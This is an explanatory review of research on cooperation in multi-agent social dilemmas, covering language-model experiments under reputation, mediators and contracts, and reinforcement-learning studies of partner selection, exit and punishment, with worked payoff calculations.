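In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Universal defection is a Nash equilibrium in a single round of these dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers another outcome to such a single-round equilibrium, Repetition, Reputation+, mediation and contracts can each sustain that outcome in equilibrium, provided w is high enough in the repeated conditions. Their proof for Reputation+ uses the simple standing norm, under which agents cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest.

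The equilibrium in the theorem is subgame perfect, which means that carrying out a punishment is in the punisher's interest when the time comes. For Reputation−, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that a Nash equilibrium exists, in which the threat of punishment need not be credible. The proof for Reputation+ assumes an unlimited record. The experiments used records of three rounds, so only the weaker result applies to both conditions, and Reputation+ had less of a theoretical advantage there than the theorem suggests. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem shows that agents can cooperate in equilibrium but not that they will.

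Reputation gave the models enough incentive to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects on a cooperator immediately gains 1 point, but it can expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points if its next three partners see this and defect in response. In the Traveller's Dilemma, it gains 1 point and loses 5.9. In the Trust Game, a partner that defects on the investor gains 10 points and loses 11.7, so the gain and loss are much closer. Yet under reputation the models cooperated most in the Trust Game and hardly at all in the Traveller's Dilemma, so the size of the incentive does not explain where reputation failed. The Trust Game may be easier because the investor has nothing to gain by defecting on a partner that shares.

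### Why more history did not help

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. The models cited uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. They occasionally cited reciprocity under repetition, but not under reputation. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but here it matches the models' behaviour. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, so a bad record hurt an agent. A good record seems to have helped little, because the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Part of that difference may be a general decline in cooperation after the first round, since partners lack a record only at the start.

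Many records were also bad from the start. In the first round of the Public Goods game and the Traveller's Dilemma, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time. Any partners who punish those defections then get bad records too, as B and C did in the example.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the reputation conditions struggled partly because they showed agents a history without giving them a way to agree on a norm for interpreting it. One model can interpret B's refusal as deserved punishment while another interprets it as cheating. Theory gives this explanation some support. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018 that the eight stable norms can lose their stability when agents observe different things. CoopEval's records were accurate, so any disagreement would have come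 from how agents interpreted them, but this could affect an agent's standing in much the same way as differing observations.

The longer history in Reputation+ seems to have brought no consistent benefit. Tewolde also suggests that the additional information may have become clutter, but the evidence that it did harm is thin. Almost two thirds of the gap between Reputation− and Reputation+ comes from the Trust Game, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma Reputation+ did better in two of the five settings tested. The models seem not to have worked out what a good reputation was worth. Under Reputation−, they earned 1.54 points a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma at w = 0.7 and only 1.32 at w = 0.9, although a longer future should make a good record more valuable.

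### Populations that develop a norm

Vallinder and Hughes had found more encouraging results with models from 2024, in an experiment that gave agents a way to pass on norms. Twelve agents running on the same model played a donor game for 12 rounds. In each round, each donor chose what share of its resources to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. Pairings were random and no two agents met twice, so no agent could repay a partner directly. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the agent that received that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

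After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes ran the process five times for each model. Donations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents rose strongly in three runs but not in two. The first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources in the three runs where donations rose strongly, and 44% and 47% in the others. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold below which a population ends up in mutual defection, though five runs are too few to establish one. Populations of GPT-4o became less generous in all five runs. Some populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then collapsed.

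Here the longer history did help. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less in the Claude populations, and the modest growth in the Gemini populations disappeared. The agents may have learned to recognise justified punishment, but Vallinder and Hughes point out that a longer history also gives an agent information about how generous the population is in general. One tenth-generation Claude strategy that they print fits this second explanation better. It bases donations mainly on what the recipient gave, but also gives less if the recipient's own beneficiary had been stingy. Under a norm of justified punishment, donors would instead excuse a recipient for giving little to somebody stingy.

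The experiment differs from CoopEval in three ways that favour a common norm. New agents read the strategies of successful ones, all agents in a population used the same model, and each agent committed to a strategy before play began. CoopEval used six different models, which judged one another without such preparation.

Agents can also share their judgements directly. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a donation game in which no pair meets twice. They prove that self-interested agents always defect if only the two participants learn what happened. If the recipient can tell everyone, an equilibrium with cooperation exists when agents value the next round at least c/b times as much as the current one. In experiments with eight language models, recipients broadcast messages in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and cooperated more than groups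 that could not gossip. Those groups had no public information, so the comparison does not separate the value of a shared judgement from the value of knowing what a partner did. But Zhu and colleagues also tried simple good-or-bad signals, which could not fully replace the messages. That fits Tewolde's view that agents need help interpreting a record as well as access to it.

### Mediators and contracts

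The two most successful mechanisms in CoopEval made memory unnecessary. One is a mediator, a program that plays for any agent that delegates its move and can base its action on how many agents delegate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. If its partner delegates, an agent gets 2 points by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting, because the mediator then defects for the partner. If its partner does not delegate, the mediator defects for the agent, so the agent does no worse than by defecting itself. Two strangers can therefore cooperate in a single round.

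A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both agents agree that whoever defects gives the other 2 points. Defecting on a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 points for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, more than the 1 point for mutual defection. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the partner does, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

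The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, and all of them voted on the proposals. A winning mediator applied to every player who delegated to it, while a winning contract took effect once every player had signed. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, so a single competent designer was often enough. Contracts did better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have benefited them. Once selection had reduced the share of such models, the two mechanisms did equally well.

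Contracts had a high average score, but the results were unequal. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have got from full cooperation, because other players paid it. In the Public Goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs. Both mechanisms also need an authority to carry out the mediator's plan or enforce payments. The vote gave the players a common rule, which the reputation conditions lacked. A fairer comparison might let agents vote, before they play, on a norm for judging one another's records.

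A follow-up preprint, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), tested another route to cooperation in a single round. The researchers told models how similar their partner's decisions were to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. An agent that cooperates can expect more cooperation if its partner is likely to make the same choice. In this version of the game, that argument favours cooperating once the likelihood exceeds one half, which is also the value of c/b. The argument is controversial because choosing to cooperate does not cause the partner to do so. When the researchers calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to moral dilemmas and personality tests, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. However, Gemini and Claude also responded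 to scores that supposedly came from dice rolls or coin tosses, so a false claim of similarity could lead them to cooperate with a defector.

### Partners assigned at random

None of CoopEval's conditions let an agent choose its partner. This matters most for reputation, because people use reputations largely to decide whom to deal with. In CoopEval, an agent that recognised a defector from its record still had to play against it. The agent could protect itself only by defecting, which added a defection to its own record for the next partner to interpret.

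An agent that could decline the match could avoid the defector without defecting itself. Agents with good records could also find one another, which random matching prevents. The scores of 0.321 and 0.227 therefore measure how well models respond to the records of strangers they must play. They do not predict what happens when agents use reputations to form and cut ties, or when customers use a market's ratings to find reliable sellers.

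## Learning agents that choose their opponents

Several years before CoopEval, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) compared chosen partners with random ones in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*. They trained selfish agents that learned by trial and error. Most agents eventually cooperated when each chose its opponents, but they learned to defect when they were paired at random. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020 and began a line of research on partner selection in deep reinforcement learning, in which agents learn using neural networks.

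### One network for choosing and one for playing

The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which is the b and c game with b = 3 and c = 1 and one point added to each payoff. In every round, each agent picked another agent and played one game with it. Several agents could pick the same partner, and the partner could not refuse. Popular agents therefore played more games, but an agent that nobody picked still played the one game it had chosen.

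Each agent has two neural networks. One takes the latest move of every other agent as input and learns which opponent to choose. The other takes the chosen opponent's latest move and learns whether to cooperate. Both use Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action. Agents usually take the action with the highest estimate, but to keep trying alternatives, they choose an opponent at random 10% of the time and a move at random 5% of the time. They earn points only by playing, so they have to learn whom to choose from the results of their games.

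An agent that sees only its opponent's latest move has four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy that move, or do the opposite. Anastassacos and colleagues call copying Tit-for-Tat, but the opponent may have made that move against another agent, so the strategy works much like an image score.

### Four phases of learning

Anastassacos and colleagues ran the simulation 14 times and identified four phases, with approximate dates.

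| Episodes | How agents choose | How agents play | What happens in the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 | Almost blindly at first, then better | Nearly all defect | Mutual defection rises |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | They increasingly pick agents that just cooperated | Most still defect | Exploitation rises and mutual defection falls steeply |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | By 10,000, 90% of the agents they pick have just cooperated | More and more play Tit-for-Tat | Exploitation falls, and mutual cooperation overtakes it at about 10,000 |
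| After 15,000 | They still pick cooperators | Tit-for-Tat is common and permanent defection is at its rarest | Most games end in mutual cooperation |

In the second phase, agents were better at choosing partners but mostly used the skill to exploit them. Any agent earns three more points when its partner cooperates. A defector gets 4 instead of 1, and a cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. An agent can therefore learn to choose cooperators without learning to cooperate, so its preference for cooperative partners is weak evidence of how it will treat them.

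Exploitation declined when agents began to defect against opponents with a bad record. An agent picked by a known defector cannot refuse the game, but it can defect too, which gives it 1 point instead of 0 and the defector 1 point instead of 4. As more agents did this, defectors found fewer victims, and cooperating became the better way to attract partners and do well against them.

An agent that retaliated against a defector was also less likely to be picked in the next round, because its own latest move was then a defection. Image scores have the same weakness, since the record does not show whether a defection was deserved. Agents that always cooperated kept a clean record while Tit-for-Tat players punished defectors. In the third phase, these constant cooperators earned the most, although Tit-for-Tat became the common strategy. Inequality between agents was also highest in that phase.

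With more random behaviour, the population moved through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. With too little, it never reached cooperation, even in twice as many episodes. Some agents have to cooperate by chance before others can learn to look for cooperators, but once most agents cooperate, random defections reduce cooperation.

### What choosing and retaliating each contribute

An agent can protect itself by choosing its partners in the games it starts and by retaliating in the games that others start. To calculate how much each is worth, suppose one agent in five is a cooperator and everybody, including the defectors, always picks a cooperator. In an average round, each cooperator starts one game, and one other cooperator and four defectors each start a game with it. Each defector plays only the game it starts. The table gives the points per round, first with the experiment's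 payoffs and then with the plain b and c payoffs, which are one point lower.

| Payoffs | Do cooperators retaliate against defectors? | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment (4, 3, 1, 0) | No | 6 | 4 |
| Experiment (4, 3, 1, 0) | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Plain (3, 2, 0, −1) | No | 0 | 3 |
| Plain (3, 2, 0, −1) | Yes | 4 | 0 |

With the plain payoffs, being a popular partner hurts an agent that never retaliates, because four defectors a round each take a point from it. Unconditional cooperators would then have to make up more than half the population to do better than defectors. Cooperators that retaliate do better than defectors even as a small minority, though the calculation favors them because it ignores the damage that retaliating does to their records.

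With the experiment's payoffs, cooperators come out ahead even without retaliating, because they get 0 points when exploited, so an extra game never lowers their score. Adding a point to every payoff makes no difference when all agents play the same number of games. Here the number depends on an agent's record, so the extra point makes popularity more valuable and helps cooperation. Anastassacos and colleagues used only this set of payoffs.

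They conclude that cooperation could not have emerged without Tit-for-Tat, but the experiment cannot establish this. The phase of exploitation shows that choosing well does not immediately lead to cooperation. However, agents could learn to retaliate in every run, so no run shows what would have happened without retaliation. A third condition, in which agents choose partners but cannot see an opponent's record while playing, would have tested the claim directly.

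### What the comparison with random matching isolates

Agents with random partners also saw their opponent's latest move before playing, so they could have learned Tit-for-Tat, but they did not. The difference between the conditions must therefore come from the choice of partner rather than from the ability to retaliate. However, when agents can choose, an agent with a good record meets different partners than it would by chance and also plays more games. Limiting how many agents can pick the same partner would show how much of the effect comes from the extra games.

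The payoffs did not rule out cooperation under random matching, even though the agents defected there. The condition for image scores, qb > c, holds easily, because agents always see their opponent's latest move (q = 1) and b is three times c. A population that already cooperated might have kept cooperating with random partners, at least if random moves were rare enough. But these agents began by learning to defect, and a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 points a game and no benefit from its good record. Partner selection made a good record valuable because it attracted more games.

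The experiment shows that letting agents choose their opponents can move a population from defection to cooperation, but not that a cooperative population needs this choice to stay cooperative. One could test this by switching to random matching after episode 15,000 and seeing whether cooperation survives.

### When there is nobody else to choose

In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) separated the two decisions more strictly by fixing one agent's behaviour while the other learned. They used only two agents, with b = 2 and c = 1. As in the earlier experiment, each agent had one network for playing and another for its connections. The agents played only if both wanted a link, and otherwise got 0 points. The researchers ran each condition 15 times, with 200,000 episodes of ten rounds in each run.

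When both agents learned everything from scratch, they did not learn to cooperate, even if they could cut or restore the link in every round. The results changed when one agent followed a fixed strategy:

- If one agent played Tit-for-Tat, cooperation could emerge even when neither could cut the link.
- If one agent always cooperated, the other learned to exploit it when the link was permanent or when they could change it only every second round.
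- If one agent always cooperated and they could change the link in every round, cooperation emerged, dipped after about episode 100,000 and then recovered.

In another condition, one agent followed a fixed rule of ostracism, connecting to its partner after cooperation and disconnecting after defection. Both agents still had to learn how to play, and ostracism alone did not produce cooperation. Ueshima and colleagues conclude that agents first learn some cooperation, that this leads them to learn ostracism, and that ostracism then strengthens the cooperation.

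In the larger population, by contrast, agents learned to pick cooperators while most agents were still defecting. The payoffs help explain why. A defector in a population gains 3 points by finding a cooperator, so it has a reason to learn early to tell cooperators from defectors. In a pair of defectors, each gets 0 points whether or not they are connected, and there is no better partner to look for. Partner choice seems to start cooperation more easily when some agents already cooperate.

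### Neighbours that can refuse

In the original experiment, a chosen agent had to play. Ren and Zeng (2024) let either agent refuse in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed 900 learning agents on a square grid, each with four neighbours. In every round, an agent decided which neighbours it was willing to play, and two neighbours played only if both were willing. It then either cooperated with all of the neighbours it played or defected against all of them. An agent could therefore treat a defector differently only by refusing to play it, not by defecting against it while cooperating with the rest.

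Each agent again had two networks, but it remembered the last four rounds instead of one. Ren and Zeng set R = 1 and P = S = 0 and varied T, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. They trained the agents for 6,000 episodes of ten rounds and repeated each experiment five times. For comparison, they also trained agents that learned only how to play and could not choose their opponents. The table gives the share of agents that cooperated at the end.

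| T | With a choice of neighbours | Without a choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 99% |
| 1.2 | 98% | 18% |

Choosing neighbours made a large difference to cooperation at T = 1.2 but hardly any at lower values, where the agents cooperated anyway. Raising the temptation T by just 5%, to 1.26, undid most of the cooperation, and only 29% of agents with a choice of neighbours still cooperated.

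How much agents remembered mattered in the same narrow range. Agents that remembered only one round cooperated 64% of the time at T = 1.20 and 19% at T = 1.22, while agents that remembered four rounds still mostly cooperated. A longer record makes it easier to tell a reliable neighbour from one that happened to cooperate last time. At T = 1.20, two neighbouring cooperators agreed to play 77% of the time early in training, compared with 45% for two defectors.

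These agents were not purely selfish, which limits the comparison with Anastassacos and colleagues. The learning signal combined an agent's payoff with a comparison to the population's average payoff for the opposite move, which counted more when more neighbours made that move. If T is 1.2 and an agent has four cooperative neighbours that are all willing to play, cooperating earns it 4 points and gives a learning signal of 4. Defecting earns it 4.8 points, but subtracting the cooperators' average of about 3.5 four times and dividing by five gives a signal of roughly −1.9.

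With this formula, agents therefore learn to do what their neighbours do, including defecting among defectors. This could explain much of the cooperation at T = 1.1, where choice was unnecessary, but it cannot explain the gap at T = 1.2 between agents with and without a choice, because both had the same kind of signal. The game was also gentler than a true Prisoner's Dilemma. Since P and S were equal, an agent facing a defector earned the same whether it cooperated, defected or refused to play. A lower S would give cooperators more reason to refuse, but they would also lose more from each mistake.

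### Adding a separate punishment

In the original experiment, an agent that retaliated by defecting against a defector gained a point, but punishment often lowers the punisher's own payoff. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, added punishment as a separate action after each game and combined it with partner selection and reputation. Their main populations had five agents, and they ran each simulation 20 times, with 2,000 episodes of ten rounds per run. Agents either chose a partner at the start of an episode or got one at random, and kept that partner for all ten rounds. As before, a chosen agent could not refuse.

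Agents chose partners by a public reputation score, which changed as follows:

- Cooperating added one point and defecting took one away.
- Punishing a defector added two points.
- Punishing a cooperator took away three.

The researchers tested punishment by the partner, by an uninvolved third party and by both, each with chosen and with random partners. Punishing somebody took 10 points of reward from the punisher and 3 from the target. If the target had defected, the punisher received 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2. The second version resembles the practice in some societies of letting people who punish a wrongdoer take his property.

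When agents lost 3 points overall for punishing a defector, all six combinations ended in defection, including those with partner selection. A punisher could expect its better reputation to attract partners, but not enough to make up for the loss. Agents could also leave the punishing to others, the same second-order free riding that threatens image scores. Any cooperation in the study therefore depended on an outside reward for punishers.

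This seems to contradict the earlier result, where partner selection led to cooperation without any outside reward. The difference may be that agents in the earlier experiment retaliated by defecting, which did not require them to give up points. Training time could also explain it, since the population in that experiment was still mostly defecting after 2,000 episodes, though episodes in the two studies are not directly comparable. In addition, an agent could raise its reputation score by punishing as well as by cooperating.

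In both studies, information about agents' conduct did little to help cooperation when agents were matched at random and could not use it to choose partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi also gave randomly matched agents both reputations and past moves, and cooperation did not emerge. Showing agents the reputation score while they played helped cooperation when third parties did the punishing, but not when partners did. Showing it to them while they decided whether to punish made cooperation less likely in both cases.

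### What newer work confirms and revises

These experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and their agents are small networks that knew nothing about the game before training. CoopEval's language models, by contrast, cooperated to some extent with random partners when they could see records. The failure of learning agents to cooperate under random matching therefore applies to agents that have to discover cooperation for themselves, and may not apply to models that have read about it.

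Recent theory supports the finding that some random behaviour is necessary. In the two-round model of Russell and colleagues, partner selection has no effect when all agents behave alike. In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, random moves created some of the first differences between agents, which is consistent with the failure of runs in which agents explored too little.

The same model weakens the claim that cooperation requires retaliation. Its agents cannot retaliate, yet cooperating can earn them more than defecting if the benefit is large enough and the agents differ enough. With b = 3 and c = 1, two rounds are too few for this, so retaliation may make partner selection effective at ordinary payoffs without being necessary in every case.

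Agents in the original experiment could see only one move, which ruled out more elaborate strategies and may also explain Tit-for-Tat's place in the results. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes memory-two bilateral reciprocity, a strategy that researchers discovered by training several learning agents together and that did well in both simulations and mathematical analysis. Agents in the original experiment also could not recognise an opponent while playing. Son and colleagues have since studied the role of opponent identity in a 2026 paper on networks.

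An agent choosing from a whole population needs information about every candidate, which many agents will not have. Several of the more recent studies cited in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) instead examine agents that can only leave a partner they already know.

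## Agents that can leave a partner

Unlike the agents of Anastassacos and colleagues, an agent that can only leave needs to know just what its current partner did, and its next partner is chosen at random. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation*, call this perhaps the weakest form of partner selection, one step away from random matching.

### Early work on exit

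Schuessler (1989), in *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity*, ran a contest of strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players could leave after every game. He meant it to represent a large, anonymous society. Cooperation could emerge even though the strategies had no memory, players had no reputations, and nobody could trace a defector. EdK-Group, in *Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation*, extended the result to a wider set of strategies, including some that stayed with defectors and tried to improve them. Uncooperative players did badly even though they could exploit a partner, leave, and start again with somebody who knew nothing about them.

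*From TIT-for-TAT to OUT-for-TAT* (Hayashi, 1993) describes a contest in which two computer programs played each other only if each selected the other. One effective program, Out-for-Tat, gave first priority to its last partner unless that partner had just defected. Hayashi calls it Tit-for-Tat applied to partner selection, because it is equally nice, simple, responsive and forgiving. Vanberg and Congleton had tested a similar strategy, Opt-for-Tat, a year earlier. According to *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, it was more successful than Tit-for-Tat in tournaments like Axelrod's.

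Later researchers call leaving in response to a partner's behaviour "conditional dissociation". Most had studied it alongside other factors that support cooperation on their own. In *Leave and let leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) studied it in isolation and found that it can sustain a significant level of cooperation if individuals live long enough.

### Why cheats run short of victims

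Suppose cooperators always cooperate and follow Out-for-Tat, while defectors always defect and leave after every round. Two cooperators stay together for ten rounds on average before chance separates them, and every other pair breaks up after one round. Unattached agents pair up at random. The table gives average payoffs per round with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Cooperators in the population | Cooperators among unattached agents | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
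|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 24% | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 72% | 1.89 | 2.15 |

When half the population cooperates, most cooperators are already in lasting partnerships, so a defector looking for a new partner finds a cooperator only about one time in four. Defecting pays when defectors are rare (bottom row), but as they become more common, they meet one another more often. If the more successful type spreads, a population that starts with more than about 9% cooperators settles at about 91%, but if it starts with fewer, the cooperators die out.

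If two cooperators stay together for four rounds or fewer on average, cooperators never do better than defectors, whatever the mix of the two. This fits the finding that individuals must live long enough for cooperation to succeed.

Experiments with people also suggest that cooperators and defectors can coexist. In *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2016), cooperative pairs stayed together and pairs with a defector broke up. Participants cooperated 56% of the time over 60 rounds.

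An exit option lets cheats escape retaliation, but it also lets their partners punish them by leaving. In simulations by Graser and colleagues, the second effect was stronger, and populations with the option evolved substantially more cooperation than populations without it.

### What one act of cooperation earns

Russell and colleagues derive the size of this effect for learning agents that have only a fixed probability of cooperating. They use the following payoffs:

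| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b | 0 |
| Agent defects | b + c | c |

An agent plays two rounds, the first with a partner drawn at random from the population. The pair stays together for the second round only if both cooperate. Otherwise the agent gets a new random partner. Let y be the first partner's probability of cooperating, and let μ and V be the mean and variance of this probability across the population.

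1. In the first round, a cooperative partner is worth b whatever the agent does, so cooperating costs the agent exactly c.
2. If the agent defects, the pair breaks up. The next partner cooperates with probability μ on average.
3. If the agent cooperates, its partner does too with probability y. That partner then stays and cooperates again with probability y. With probability 1 − y the partner defects, and an average newcomer takes its place. The chance of meeting cooperation in the second round is therefore y² + (1 − y)μ.
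4. Averaged over all possible first partners, this comes to μ + (the average of y² − μ²). The expression in brackets is the variance, so the result is μ + V.
5. Cooperating in the first round therefore raises the expected payoff in the second by bV.
6. Cooperating in the second round costs c again and brings nothing, because no third round follows.

The total gain from cooperating is bV − 2c. The variance V appears because the agent keeps good partners more often than bad ones, which is worth more when good and bad partners differ more. Among identical agents the variance is zero, so the advantage disappears. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly notes that for fully rational players, changing partners is equivalent to staying.

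Suppose half the agents cooperate with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. After cooperating, an agent's next partner cooperates with probability 0.66, compared with 0.5 after defecting. With c = 1, the gain over two rounds is 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 at b = 15, and 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 at b = 10. The same population would therefore learn to cooperate more at b = 15 and less at b = 10.

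### How large the benefit must be

For two rounds, the paper's stated condition of b > 4c is necessary but not sufficient. The derivation in its appendix subtracts c once for each round, so b must exceed 8c even when the variance is at its maximum of one quarter.

The weaker condition describes only the first-round decision, where the gain is bV − c. An agent that could learn a separate probability of cooperating for each round would start to cooperate in the first round once that gain became positive. The agents in this model use one probability for both rounds, so learning to cooperate in the first also means cooperating in the last.

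The required benefit falls towards 4c as games get longer. Russell and colleagues prove that the gain over H rounds is at least (H − 1)(bV − c) − c. They state this result for cases where the two-round gain is positive, but their proof doesn't need that condition. At the highest possible variance, a benefit of 5c is therefore enough in a five-round game, and about 4.2c is enough in a 20-round game. Even less may be enough, because the formula leaves out any advantage that lasts beyond the next round. In the example with b = 10, adding a third round turns the loss of 0.4 into a gain of at least 0.2.

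### Keeping defectors together

Russell and colleagues also tested the reverse rule, under which a pair stays together only if both defect. This rule gives agents exactly the same incentive to cooperate over two rounds as Out-for-Tat does.

An agent that cooperates always gets a new partner, which cooperates with probability μ. An agent that defects keeps its partner if the partner defects too, and partners that defect are less cooperative than average. Its next partner therefore cooperates with probability μ − V, so the difference is again V. In the example, a cooperator's next partner cooperates 50% of the time, while a defector's cooperates 34% of the time.

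Out-for-Tat lets cooperators keep good partners, and the reverse rule leaves defectors with bad ones. Learning depends only on the difference in payoff between cooperating and defecting, so both rules have the same effect on behaviour, although agents earn less under the reverse rule.

Once there is a third round, the two rules no longer match exactly for individual agents. Out-for-Tat preserves a good partnership only as long as the agent keeps cooperating. For an agent that cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating in the first round raises the third-round partner's probability of cooperating by 0.072 under Out-for-Tat and by 0.008 under the reverse rule. For an agent that cooperates 10% of the time, the increases are 0.008 under Out-for-Tat and 0.072 under the reverse rule. Out-for-Tat's longer-term reward therefore goes mainly to agents that already cooperate, while the reverse rule puts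 more pressure on agents that rarely do.

If partners always stay together, cooperating has no such effect, so each act of cooperation loses c. Against a Tit-for-Tat partner, which this model rules out, cooperating in the first round would raise the probability that the partner cooperates in the second from 0 to 1. The gain over two rounds would be b − 2c, which is positive whenever b exceeds 2c. A partner that responds to an agent's choices can therefore create a much stronger incentive to cooperate than the option to replace a partner that doesn't.

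### Where learning stops

Over two rounds, the gain from cooperating is the same for every agent, so all agents adjust in the same direction. Agents that cooperate with probability near one half change fastest, while those that almost always cooperate or defect hardly change. The agents so become more alike, which reduces the variance and the gain. Russell and colleagues prove that a population with enough initial variance becomes more cooperative on average but never fully cooperative. Learning stops when bV falls to 2c.

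In the example with b = 15, their equations imply that this happens quite early. Cooperation rises from 90% to about 94% in the cooperative half of the population and from 10% to about 21% in the other half, so the average increases only from 50% to 57%.

These equations describe average learning, but real learning is noisy, so Russell and colleagues also ran 30 simulations of 1,000 agents, each lasting 5 million episodes, with b = 3 and c = 0.1. Under both Out-for-Tat and the reverse rule, the population split into a cooperative cluster and a defecting one. When partners always stayed or always switched, defection took over.

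The benefit was 30 times the cost, a much higher ratio than in most experiments. Even so, the agents' starting probabilities had a variance of only 0.05, less than the 0.067 that the average equations require, so chance must have helped produce the cooperative cluster. When an agent learns from a few lucky or unlucky games, it can move away from the rest of the population, which creates the variance that partner selection needs. In another simulation, all agents started with a probability of one half, and a cooperative cluster formed only when they learned in larger steps.

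### Learning both when to leave and how to play

The theory assumes a leaving rule and agents that cannot respond to their partners. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) dropped both assumptions. Twenty agents played episodes of 20 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, an agent saw its partner's move and chose whether to stay or leave. If either left, both joined the pool of available agents and got random partners. Agents knew nothing about a new partner.

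The agents used Q-learning and had separate rules for new and existing partners. With a new partner, they had no previous move to respond to, so they could only choose to cooperate or defect. From the second round on, they could respond to the partner's last move. They also learned one rule for whether to leave after the first round and another for later rounds. The table shows how behaviour changed, averaged over 20 simulations.

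| Episodes | With a new partner | With an existing partner |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Agents learn to defect. Most then stay, or leave only if the partner cooperated | Defection and frequent leaving |
| 100 to 10,000 | Little change | More agents defect permanently or play Tit-for-Tat, and Out-for-Tat appears |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Little change | Out-for-Tat becomes the main leaving rule |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Little change | Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperation replace permanent defection |
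| After 1 million | Most defect, then stay | Most cooperate unconditionally or play Tit-for-Tat, and many leave defectors |

Agents learned to defect in the first round with a new partner because a stranger could neither recognise them nor retaliate until the next round. Once most agents did this, leaving became unattractive, since the next partner would almost certainly defect too. An agent that stayed could at least learn how its partner behaved and respond. Some agents left only after a partner had cooperated, taking the 5 points and looking for another partner to exploit.

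Out-for-Tat became common before cooperation did. Similarly, the agents that chose their opponents had learned to pick cooperators while most agents still defected. Out-for-Tat then makes cooperation more likely, because two cooperators who find each other stay together.

If two Tit-for-Tat agents both defected in the first round, they would keep copying each other's defection until one made a random move. An unconditional cooperator can break this deadlock by cooperating in the second round, even if its partner doesn't cooperate until the third. The mixture of the two strategies may therefore matter, because unconditional cooperators can restart cooperation while Tit-for-Tat agents limit what a cheat can gain.

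Cooperation levelled off at about 75%. About a quarter of agents were still changing partners after each round, so most of the remaining defection could have come from first meetings. Agents matched at random quickly learned to defect. However, random matching removes both repeated play and the choice to stay, so this comparison does not show how much the option to leave contributed to cooperation. A third condition with permanent pairs would have shown whether the agents could learn to cooperate through Tit-for-Tat alone.

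### How a bad start deters serial cheating

Russell and colleagues call the initial defection a "hazing period", a term also used in earlier theory of games in which two players start again after a deviation. The hazing period makes every new partnership begin with a loss, so an agent that keeps changing partners takes that loss repeatedly.

To see how much this deters cheating, suppose every partner defects for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperates until somebody defects. A serial cheat always defects and leaves each partner after getting one payoff of 5. A loyal agent goes through the same initial rounds of defection, then cooperates with one partner for the rest of a 20-round episode.

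| Rounds of initial defection | Serial cheat's average | Loyal agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

One round of initial defection removes almost all the advantage of cheating. The small advantage that remains fits Russell and colleagues' observation that no cooperative equilibrium exists for such short sequences if players simply start again after a deviation.

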